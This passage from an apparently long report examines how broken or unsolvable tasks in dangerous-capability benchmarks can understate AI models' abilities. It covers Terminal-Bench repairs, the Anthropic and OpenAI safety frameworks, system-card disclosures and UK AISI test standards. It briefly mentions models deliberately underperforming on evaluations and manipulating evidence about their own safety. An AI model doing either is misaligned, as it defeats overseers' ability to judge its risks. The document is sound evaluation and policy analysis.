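The audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 also measured how repairs changed the scores. The suite's 89 tasks had gone through human review, AI review and deliberate attempts to cheat before release, but users filed more than 50 defect reports within months. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined these reports with transcripts, AI reviews and reruns of the reference solutions in *Benchmarks as Software*. Maintainers approved the repairs and released them as version 2.1.

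The new version repairs 28 tasks, some of which had more than one type of defect. In 57% of the 28, the instructions and the grader did not match. One grader, for example, required a database file to remain identical byte for byte, which the instructions did not mention. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. In 29%, the environment had problems, such as too little memory. The repaired tasks give the reference solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needs.

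The AI reviewers found 20 of the 28 tasks that needed repair (71.4%). They also flagged 15 tasks that the maintainers did not repair, so 57.1% of the tasks they flagged were among those repaired. Cheaper AI reviewers often disagreed about which tasks outside changes had affected, so Buchanan and colleagues relied on rerunning the reference solutions to find those tasks.

They then tested 19 agents on both versions. The scores roughly followed this line:

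new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

On this line, an agent that scored 48% on the old version would score about 52% on the new one and cross a 50% threshold. The paper mentions an increase of more than 10 points, but that seems to describe the largest gains rather than the average. Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code scored over 7 points above the line and rose three places, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before. Because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, this pattern fits the earlier arithmetic, in which unsolvable tasks lower the scores of strong models more. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions.

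Repairing a task can introduce new errors. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs just loosened the grader until the symptom disappeared. A repaired task should therefore accept the reference solution and still reject wrong answers, as Ding and Wu also recommend for CyberGym.

Even a repaired suite may give some agents too little time. More than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ran out of time. Two agent programs using GPT-5.4 differed by 20 points under the standard limit, and the gap closed when they had more time.

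### What a published audit should contain

A reader should be able to work out from an audit how far the defects could have changed a model's score. That requires at least:

- **The version** of the tasks, environment and grader, since a result for Terminal-Bench 2.0 does not describe version 2.1.
- **The tasks checked** and how the auditors chose them. Without this, readers might apply the 59.4% figure to all of SWE-bench Verified.
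- **The method**, including who reviewed the tasks, what evidence they saw and how many suspected defects they rejected.
- **The defects by type**, with separate counts for tasks that nobody can pass, tasks that reject some correct answers and tasks that accept wrong ones.
- **Scores before and after repair**, from the same models with the same budgets.

Few audits include all of this. Of the four largest discussed here that counted defects in a single suite, only one includes new scores.

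| Suite | Tasks reviewed | Defective tasks | Scores after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 struggled with them | 82 | None; OpenAI stopped reporting results on the suite |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, chosen by an automated filter | 200 or 249, depending on the reviewers | None; OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
| CyberGym | All 1,507 | 338 with inconsistent materials | None |
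| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | All 89 | 28 | 19 agents tested on both versions |

An audit that supports a rule-out claim should also report how many of the model's failed tasks have a working reference solution. If a model failed 40 tasks and only 15 of them have a working reference solution, the other 25 failures are much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

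## What developers' safety frameworks require

Anthropic's safety framework does not mention solvable tasks, reference solutions, expert baselines or defect audits, and OpenAI's contains little about how to design a test. When these companies look for broken tasks, as OpenAI did in SWE-bench Verified, they seem to do so by choice. Some general wording in both frameworks could cover broken tasks. Both companies also have ways of limiting the harm from a misleadingly low score.

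### The current texts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

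The policy has four capability thresholds. One covers AI systems that could help people with basic training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers systems that could help well-resourced teams develop new ones. A third covers systems that could carry out serious sabotage, and the last covers the automation of research, which for now means AI research. None covers cyberattacks, so the policy has no threshold for judging a low cyber score such as Claude Sonnet 5's.

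OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework is version 2, dated April 15, 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI said it would revise the framework, but it was still using the existing version when it placed Astra at Critical in September. OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

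According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework "does not discuss details of the capability evals", so it is very unlikely to require a reference solution for each task.

In the table, "explicit" means the text states the duty, and "implied" means a reader could reasonably read its general wording as covering broken tasks.

| Subject | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
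|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks, reference solutions, expert baselines, defect audits | No mention | No rule, going by AI Lab Watch's description |
| Elicitation | Implied: "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | Explicit: tests should measure "the full extent of model capabilities" |
| Validity of tests | Implied: staff look for "potential methodological weaknesses" | Implied: tests should "closely track the potential for the severe harm" |
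| Publication | Explicit for evaluations and "their results", with redactions; no mention of task defects | A general aim to "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient" |
| Outside review | Explicit in some cases, by "at least one external reviewer" | A general commitment to work with experts "across and beyond OpenAI" |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" | An internal advisory group recommends, and OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject" |

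Anthropic's recommendations on sabotage come closest to requiring solvable tasks. Anthropic suggests that as the risk grows, a developer will probably need capability assessments "demonstrating that AI models lack the ability" to carry out irreversible sabotage. Failure on an impossible task does not show that a model lacks this ability, so a developer that took the recommendation literally would have to show that its sabotage tasks were solvable. But this is one of the industry recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow.

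The recommendations on automated research call for "very high evidentiary standards" because AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. The text does not address ordinary faults, such as a server that never starts, which can mislead evaluators just as badly.

### A broken suite under each procedure

Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 tasks and sets its threshold at 25 passes. Twenty of the tasks can't be solved because they depend on a server that never starts, and nobody has noticed. The model passes 18 tasks, which puts it below the threshold even though it solved 60% of the 30 tasks that worked.

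At Anthropic, internal experts would include this result in a Risk Report, a public assessment the company issues every three to six months. Anthropic requires internal feedback on each report, focused on weak methods and missing evidence. Someone who opened the transcripts would soon find the dead server, but the policy requires feedback only on the report, where "18 out of 50" looks like an ordinary low score.

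The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on its models adding little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. At least 200 employees also see an unredacted copy, which makes it more likely that someone who worked on the tests will read it, but none of these readers has a duty to check the tasks.

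Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and is redacted so heavily that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, so they will probably ask about broken tasks. They receive a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" on their questions. But the policy does not entitle reviewers to the tasks, graders or transcripts, so a reviewer who asks why the model failed 32 tasks might be unable to verify the answer.

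Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers compliance, "not substantive outcomes". Since no procedure requires test tasks to be solvable, Anthropic could pass the review while still using the broken suite.

Reviewers can get more information than the policy guarantees. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

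Such outside reviews may soon become compulsory. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its automated-research threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The rule on outside review applies to models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether the November decision triggers it.

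At OpenAI, the 18 passes would go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework also contains a check that could catch the broken server. OpenAI releases models too often to study each one at length, so it wants tests it can repeat quickly, plus "periodic deeper dives" that validate them. If a deeper study used different tasks and found the model much more capable, someone would have a reason to investigate the low score. A study that reused the faulty server would produce the same error, and OpenAI might release several models before the next study.

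### Safeguards without proof of danger

A developer can rely less on its tests by adding safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out a capability. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its agentic uses for risky actions. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, more than three weeks after these precautions began.

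This policy works well when the evaluators know they are uncertain. Hidden defects are harder to handle because they can make a capable model look clearly safe. OpenAI acted because Astra's early results were strong. If many of the test tasks had been impossible, OpenAI might have acted later or not at all.

Precautions also take time and computing. After the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. Because precautions are this demanding, a developer will still want to rule out some capabilities, and it needs sound tests to do so.

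Some safeguards don't depend on a dangerous-capability score. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This threshold is a comparison between models, and defective tasks distort such comparisons relatively little. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a broader system with safeguards at every stage, including isolated environments during research and close monitoring when staff use a model internally.

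Anthropic has a similar standing commitment for known chemical and biological weapons. It plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and controls on who can get exemptions. As long as these protections cover a model, a misleadingly low score on tests for that threshold should change little.

Under Anthropic's policy in February 2026, a model that crossed a certain threshold for AI research required a written case on the risks of misalignment, the possibility that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had already promised one for every future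 frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A broken task could still have lowered the model's score, but a low score would not have excused Anthropic from analysing the risk.

### Safety margins

A developer that uses a safety margin acts before its model's score reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Version 3.4 no longer contains this test and requires Anthropic to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold.

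How much protection a margin gives depends on the share of unsolvable tasks. Let *t* be the share of solvable tasks that a dangerous model would solve, and let *a* be the score at which the developer acts. The margin works as long as the dangerous model's observed score, (1 − *u*) × *t*, is at least *a*. The largest share of unsolvable tasks that it can absorb is therefore:

*u* = 1 − *a*/*t*

A developer that considers a 50% success rate dangerous and acts when a model scores 40% can tolerate 20% of the test tasks being unsolvable. If 40% of the tasks were unsolvable, it would have to act at 30%. If one shared fault made every task unsolvable, the model would score zero, so no threshold above zero would trigger action.

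Anthropic's first policy used a different kind of margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" between a tested model and the threshold. To estimate such a buffer, evaluators need to predict how a larger model would score. An impossible task misleads them because models of every size score zero on it, which suggests that even a much larger model would be safe. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it could not make confident predictions with its techniques. That decision was probably right, but impossible tasks can still mislead any developer that treats a long run of zeros as a sign that danger is far off.

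Under OpenAI's framework, if a model may be underperforming on purpose, the company can either find an elicitation method that overcomes this or use "a conservative upper bound" on the model's honest results. A similar bound would suit unsolvable tasks better than a fixed margin. A developer could calculate it by counting every failed task without an accepted solution as a pass. OpenAI did much the same on one of Astra's biology tests, where it counted refusals as successes.

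For example, suppose a model passes 24 of 60 tasks, and the developer's threshold is 30. If nine of the failed tasks have no accepted solution, the upper bound is 33, so the developer cannot rule out the capability. If the developer then finds solutions to five of the nine, the bound falls to 28 and it can rule the capability out. Developers would therefore have a reason to look for solutions. The method is deliberately cautious and probably credits the model with some tasks it could never have solved. The bound can still be too low, however, because the grader may accept the reference solution but reject a different correct answer from the model.

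### Several lines of evidence

Both companies consider more than one kind of evidence. OpenAI used expert assessments as well as test results for its August finding about Astra, and Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal evaluations, external ones where appropriate, and any other evidence the company considered. Additional evidence protects against a broken test suite only if it does not share the suite's faults, such as reliance on the same broken server.

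The evidence behind Anthropic's November decision about automated research, for example, did not come from a single suite. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold can be met if the company sees or expects AI capabilities improving at double the usual rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Broken tasks could distort this measure too. A model that has solved nearly all the sound tasks in a suite has almost no room left to improve its score, so a developer that measured progress with that suite would see a slowdown when there was none.

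### How much detail to require

Anthropic's experience supports keeping test methods out of the framework. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. The policy also specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. Anthropic replaced them with tests it considered stronger, then discovered that, on one reading, it should have amended the policy first. A rule that prescribed a file format for reference solutions, or a particular program to run them, could cause similar problems within months.

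Specific rules make it possible to notice when a developer has fallen short. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as keeping the best of several attempts or having the model reason in writing before answering. Anthropic believed the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, and it began tracking such gaps systematically. The missing buffer counted as a shortfall because the policy specified a number. The current policy specifies no number, and 20 impossible tasks would not count as a shortfall under it either.

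Outsiders cannot tell from a framework whether staff check the tasks anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI may have good internal protocols, and OpenAI's published audits show that it does at least some checking. But a company could publish the same framework and the same score whether it ran every reference solution before a test or none of them.

Anthropic acknowledges that its flexible approach "creates a challenge" because developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's arguments are adequate, and that standards bodies or auditors could enforce quality in the meantime. OpenAI already takes feedback from outside groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, when it decides which risks to track.

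A framework could require evidence that test tasks can be solved, without prescribing a method. Anthropic's rule on redactions is a useful model. The company must disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and aims to give a brief reason, but it need not reveal what it removed. A similar rule could require a developer that relies on a low score to state how many of the failed tasks have an accepted solution, from any source, while keeping the solutions secret.

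Such a rule would have stayed current when Anthropic changed its testing interval or replaced its placeholder tasks. Other developers might adopt it, since they already borrow from one another. OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Readers would still have to trust the developer's count unless someone outside the company could rerun the solutions.

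## What system cards disclose about tasks

A system card is the obvious place for a developer to state how many of a model's failed tasks have an accepted solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, does not give this number for any dangerous-capability test. It does include two expert baselines and disclose one grader's faults.

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and the capability scores below are for Mythos. Version 5.2 followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the 5.2 system card repeats several of the same tests.

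### Ten tests in one card

Anthropic reports results from ten automated tests in the parts of the September card on biology, AI research and cyberattacks, counting a pair of long virology tasks as one. The table leaves out exercises in which experts rated the model's help, because those have no fixed answers. It also leaves out three tests by METR, because the card gives no scores for them.

| What the card gives | Biology (5 tests) | AI research (1 test) | Cyber (4 tests) | Total |
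|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert baseline | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| A statement that people had solved every task | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| Tasks removed or repaired, with the reason | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| A discussion of never-solved tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| A warning that the grader may reject correct answers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 10 |

The tasks may have been checked despite the zeros. Anthropic refers readers to earlier cards for details of three of the biology tests, and its staff may run checks that they don't publish.

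All four cyber tests use software with a known bug or crash, but a known bug is not a working exploit, so none of the four counts in the second row.

Anthropic retired CyberGym because models had saturated it, and stopped running its older AI research tasks after recent models beat the highest human baselines on many of them. Anthropic does not mention the kind of defect that Ding and Wu found in CyberGym.

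In its September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed more about defects in its tests. It acknowledged that some OPQA problems could not be solved under test conditions and that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro made errors. These disclosures show that OpenAI looked for such faults in some of its tests.

### A baseline from 57 people

Anthropic's card includes two expert baselines, and the better documented one is for an RNA design test from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Solvers get a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an unidentified experiment. They must predict the numbers for other sequences and then design new sequences that would score as high as possible. The data are unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them.

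Dyno has given the test to 57 people since 2018, drawn from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, and Dyno graded its work by the same rubric. Anthropic compares the model's average score over eight attempts with the 75th percentile of the human scores and with the best human score.

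Like OpenAI's test on protein mutations, this task has no single answer that counts as solving it, but on this one a person has reached even the higher threshold. If noise in the laboratory data limits the achievable score, it limited the human scores too.

The comparison has some gaps, since the card does not describe the computers or software that people used. Anthropic also ran a version in which the model had 24 hours and could study eight graded reports by an earlier model. It left human scores off the chart for that version because the participants had no such help.

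Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction, and one of its prediction attempts beat every person. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic considers the automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and also relies on experts who worked with the model. Its conclusion therefore depends on human judgements that have no comparable baseline.

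### Ratings that no model has reached

The experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4.

A rating that no model has received is hard to interpret for the same reason as a task that has never been solved. The model may fall short, or the exercise may make a 4 almost impossible to earn. Anthropic could find out which by having a world-leading specialist answer through the same chat window, without telling the raters. If the specialist got a 4, the model's 2 would be much stronger evidence that the model falls short.

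The card for Mythos 5.2 has a similar problem with its biology exercise, where teams had 16 hours and no report has scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. In further results that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders also estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

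These figures suggest that the model helps a lot, but they also show that the time limit is demanding. If the work normally takes weeks, even the best specialists might not produce a highly feasible plan in 16 hours. Testing such specialists under the same limit would show whether the result of 3 out of 10 reflects the model's ability or the difficulty of the exercise.

An exercise in the September card came closer to providing this comparison. Five teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The specialists' scores provide a reference point for the generalists' scores, but every team had the model's help, so the exercise does not show what specialists could do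 without it.

### Tests on a reduced set of tasks

For ExploitGym, Anthropic's September card uses the 869 publicly released tasks, not the full 898. Comparing the two breakdowns shows that the smaller set has 18 fewer tasks on ordinary programs, four fewer on the V8 browser engine and seven fewer on the Linux kernel. Anthropic does not mention the 29 missing tasks.

The reason the 29 tasks are missing matters, because removing hard but sound tasks would make a model look stronger. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's score as 42.4%. If that is a share of 898 tasks, Astra solved about 381. Leaving out the 29 tasks would raise its score to 43.8% if it had failed them all, or lower it to 40.5% if it had solved them all.

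Other differences are probably larger. Anthropic doesn't specify in its text or caption whether the usual software defences were on. In the suite's original paper, Mythos Preview had far fewer successes with them on. Anthropic also has each model judge whether its own exploits used the intended bug. The researchers validated this kind of check against expert-reviewed cases, but a model that judges more strictly will get a lower score for the same exploits.

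Mythos 5.2 later solved 341 of the 869 tasks, or 39%. Mowshowitz notes in his review of the card that not all of the tasks are solvable. If 60–70% are solvable, as the designers estimate, the model solved between 56% and 65% of the solvable tasks. A reader who saw only the 39% would think the model was further from the highest possible score than it was.

Another Anthropic cyber test, called OSS-Fuzz after the Google service behind it, uses a subset of roughly 830 program entry points. Here Anthropic does state its criterion, which is that each entry point has a known input that causes a crash, but it does not say how many others it left out.

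### Changes with a stated reason

The clearest report of removed tasks in the September card concerns a test of safeguards, in which an AI attacker tries to get a protected model to help with jobs such as encrypting a victim's files. Anthropic removed two tasks because they "broke with our new sandboxing." It added seven others, then reran the test on Fable 5.1 and three earlier models so that all four faced the same tasks.

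A broken task is dangerous here because the attacker's failure counts as a success for the safeguards. Anthropic could check for this by running the same attacks with the safeguards switched off. If the attacker still failed every time, the task might be broken.

The card describes the consequences of the new sandboxing for this one test only, although a stricter environment can break tasks in any suite.

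Anthropic also reports updating the software that runs the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions that include images, so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. After the update, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for its risk assessment, and both models remain far above the experts' average of 0.221. But a shift of 0.03 or 0.04 could change the conclusion if a score were close to its threshold.

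### A low score used as evidence

CoBench is the test in the September card where a low score most directly supports a rule-out claim. The model gets a copy of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past moment, and has to find the cause of a technical problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found.

Anthropic believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, which Anthropic counts as further evidence that the model cannot replace them.

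Engineers solved every problem, which is good reason to think that each one has an answer. But they may have found it by running new experiments or reading later logs, which the model cannot do with only a copy of the earlier material. Anthropic has to remove the answer from that copy, and the card does not show that what remains is always enough to work it out. If more than 15% of the problems could not be diagnosed from the remaining material, no model could reach 85%.

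Anthropic could test this by giving the same copies to engineers who had not worked on the problems. Their scores would also show whether 85% is a sensible threshold. For now, the result is reasonable supporting evidence, and Anthropic gives it about that much weight. The company says the most significant factor in the decision was its staff's daily experience with the model.

In the card, Anthropic also questions a CoBench score that conflicts with that experience. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on CoBench, but staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests the model may have run shorter investigations than its budget allowed, but doubts this changed the score much.

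Anthropic's newer CVE Rediscovery test has the same advantage as CoBench. It uses 1,829 software flaws that others had already found and published. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them. The remaining 190 or so are probably hard for the model rather than impossible, as long as the code it received contains the flaw and the grader recognises a correct description.

### Flat scores on OSS-Fuzz

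The OSS-Fuzz results could indicate a score ceiling. In this test, a model has to find a flaw in a program and develop an exploit for it, with partial credit for each stage. The three models were almost equal at finding any flaw but far apart at the hardest stage, taking control of what the program does next.

| Model | Trials with any credit | Top scores |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
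| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

Anthropic concludes that the three models are roughly equal at finding vulnerabilities. That may be right, but the scores would also be similar if about a fifth of the programs had no flaw that a model could reach and all three models had found nearly everything else. Anthropic says that the programs have known crashing inputs and that they are fully patched, but it does not explain whether the known crashes still work in the versions it tested.

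The overlap between the models' failures would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose each model had one trial on each of the 830 entry points. All three would fail on about seven of them if their failures were independent, and on about 166 if they all failed on the same ones. A large overlap would give auditors a short list to inspect, but it would not prove a fault, because very hard programs would also produce a large overlap.

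The 17 top scores are even harder to interpret, because a top score may be possible on far fewer than 830 programs. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers partly because it had not yet seen novel offensive capability. The card gives no cyber test score that would put a model in the higher tier.

Results for each task would often show whether the task can be solved. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits in 250 trials, with five trials on each of 50 types of crash. The total doesn't show whether the five failures were spread across several types, which would mean every type was solvable, or all fell on one type, which might then be impossible.

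### Low scores that carry no weight

The lowest biology score in Anthropic's card is 1 out of 10. In this test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio supplied, the model designs DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and still get past DNA suppliers' checks. The designs must meet five criteria for each of ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen, in a single attempt.

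The lower of the two concern levels requires success on all ten pathogens by at least one method, so no model could reach it if even one pathogen were impossible. If each pathogen independently had a 5% chance of being impossible, there would be about a 40% chance that no model could reach that level.

Anthropic says that the grader may exclude some valid approaches and pass designs that would not produce a working virus, so readers can't tell how much of the low score reflects the model's ability. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future system cards.

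The DNA test's faults do little harm, because Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's biology decision, makes the same point about several Claude models and observes that the assessment now focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers. Mythos 5.1 also exceeded the marks Anthropic set on the other two tests for CB-1. The faults would have been serious if Anthropic had relied on the DNA test alone to rule out CB-1.

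Astra's score in OpenAI's card is even lower, as it solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges from the outside firm Irregular. The score did not affect the model's placement because OpenAI (2026) had already placed it at Critical in cybersecurity.

Google's framework sets an alert threshold below its Critical Capability Level. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record of the document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level. A low score therefore no longer matters for the alert but could still matter for the higher level, so evidence that the hardest tasks are solvable would be most useful for assessing the higher level. Google also publishes separate risk reports, such as its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation.

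### Tasks supplied by outside firms

If Astra had been close to the Critical line, readers might have wanted to know whether anyone could solve Irregular's seven Elite challenges. They could not have learned this from the firm's public description of its test suite from 2025, which lists five levels of difficulty, ending with "Expert", and does not define an Elite level. The description also does not mention running reference solutions or measuring how many people succeed.

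Irregular explains how it grades runs. A run succeeds if a secret string appears in the model's commands or in the output within a limited number of interactions. This method is objective, as Irregular intends, but it doesn't show why a run failed.

Failed human attempts do not prove that a task is impossible either. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes a case from ExploitBench, a benchmark that includes some flaws with no public exploit. According to one of the benchmark's creators, Mythos Preview reproduced a flaw that human researchers had failed to reproduce for more than a year. An evaluator who removed tasks after a year of failed human attempts would have removed this one.

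It helps if testers publish which tasks remain unsolved. AISI states that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview later succeeded 73% of the time. *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that no run had succeeded on Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, until a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. Readers who knew about the earlier failures could then conclude that the tasks had been hard but possible, assuming AISI had not changed them in between.

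Private tasks make it harder to compare developers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores on CyScenarioBench, a cyber test, of 76.3% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, each company's scores come from unique tasks. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were unsolvable and all of Anthropic's worked, GPT-6 Cyber would have solved 76% of its solvable tasks, about the same as Claude Mythos 5.2. Nothing suggests this is the case, but readers cannot rule it out.

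Two of METR's three tests of Mythos 5.1 measure open-ended work. One requires a research report, and the other tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR found that the model performed below expert level on both and cited this as one reason to think it probably could not fully automate long research projects. These open-ended tasks have no single solution to run, so the relevant evidence that they can be solved is how experts score under the same grading. The passage in Anthropic's card that reports METR's finding gives neither the experts' scores nor the model's.

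METR based its assessment mainly on other information, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an Anthropic employee, so a fault in either test would affect the assessment less. This would be less reassuring if many of the benchmarks were also defective.

### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 because developers had no common way of reporting tests for chemical and biological risks. They were concerned that outsiders often could not judge the quality of a test from the published report. The first version of *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist when they write a system card, and outsiders can use it to assess the card.

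*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the STREAM criteria to three developers' reports from spring 2025. All three were published before STREAM, so the comparison describes what developers were already disclosing and can't show whether the standard changed their behaviour.

Anthropic's September card covers the RNA test's human baseline fairly well, judged by the standard's questions about who took part and under what conditions. It gives the number of people, the group they came from and their time limit, but few details of their equipment. For the VCT, it gives only the experts' average score.

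Where there is no human baseline, STREAM calls for an explanation and another reference point. For a Dyno test on predicting which altered virus shells will assemble correctly, Anthropic states that it has no human scores but does not explain why. It compares Mythos 5.1 with a specialised protein model instead. The card sets a mark of 0.80 for the two long virology tasks but does not give a source for it.

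A system card could meet all of STREAM's criteria for baselines and still leave readers unsure whether the tasks the model failed were solvable. Reporting how many tasks at least one expert completed would take one line per test and would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon.

For cyber tests, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, has some overlap with STREAM. It draws on discussions among the Forum's member companies and describes an emerging consensus on capability thresholds and ways to test for them. It aims to help companies assess and manage cyber risks, whereas STREAM concerns what they publish about their tests. A cyber version of STREAM would need additional questions, such as whether the software defences were on, whether anyone has a working exploit for each bug, and how many tasks no model or person has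 solved.

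## What governments require of testers and developers

Anthropic and OpenAI let their own staff decide whether test tasks need checking. Governments could require such checks in their own tests and in the duties they place on developers, but none of the main rules in the UK, the United States or the EU yet requires proof that every task in a dangerous-capability test can be solved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has required such proof for one task per category in one of its suites. The EU's code of practice for developers doesn't mention unsolvable tasks, but its general wording on the accuracy of tests plausibly covers them.

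### One solved task per category

*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out what AISI expects of anyone submitting a test to its autonomous systems suite. Some checks are compulsory and others are only recommended. The standard is undated, but it uses the name AI Safety Institute, which the institute dropped in February 2025.

| Check | Status | What it has to cover |
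|---|---|---|
| A log of a model or person completing the task | Required | One task, or one per category |
| A manual search of a model's logs for tool failures and similar faults | Required | A run of the new test on a leading model |
| Automated tests of any custom tools and graders | Required | The tools and graders |
| Tasks that are hard but "theoretically possible" | Recommended | The new test as a whole |
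| Asking an expert how they would do the task | Recommended | No number given |
| An automated run from start to finish | Recommended | At least one task |

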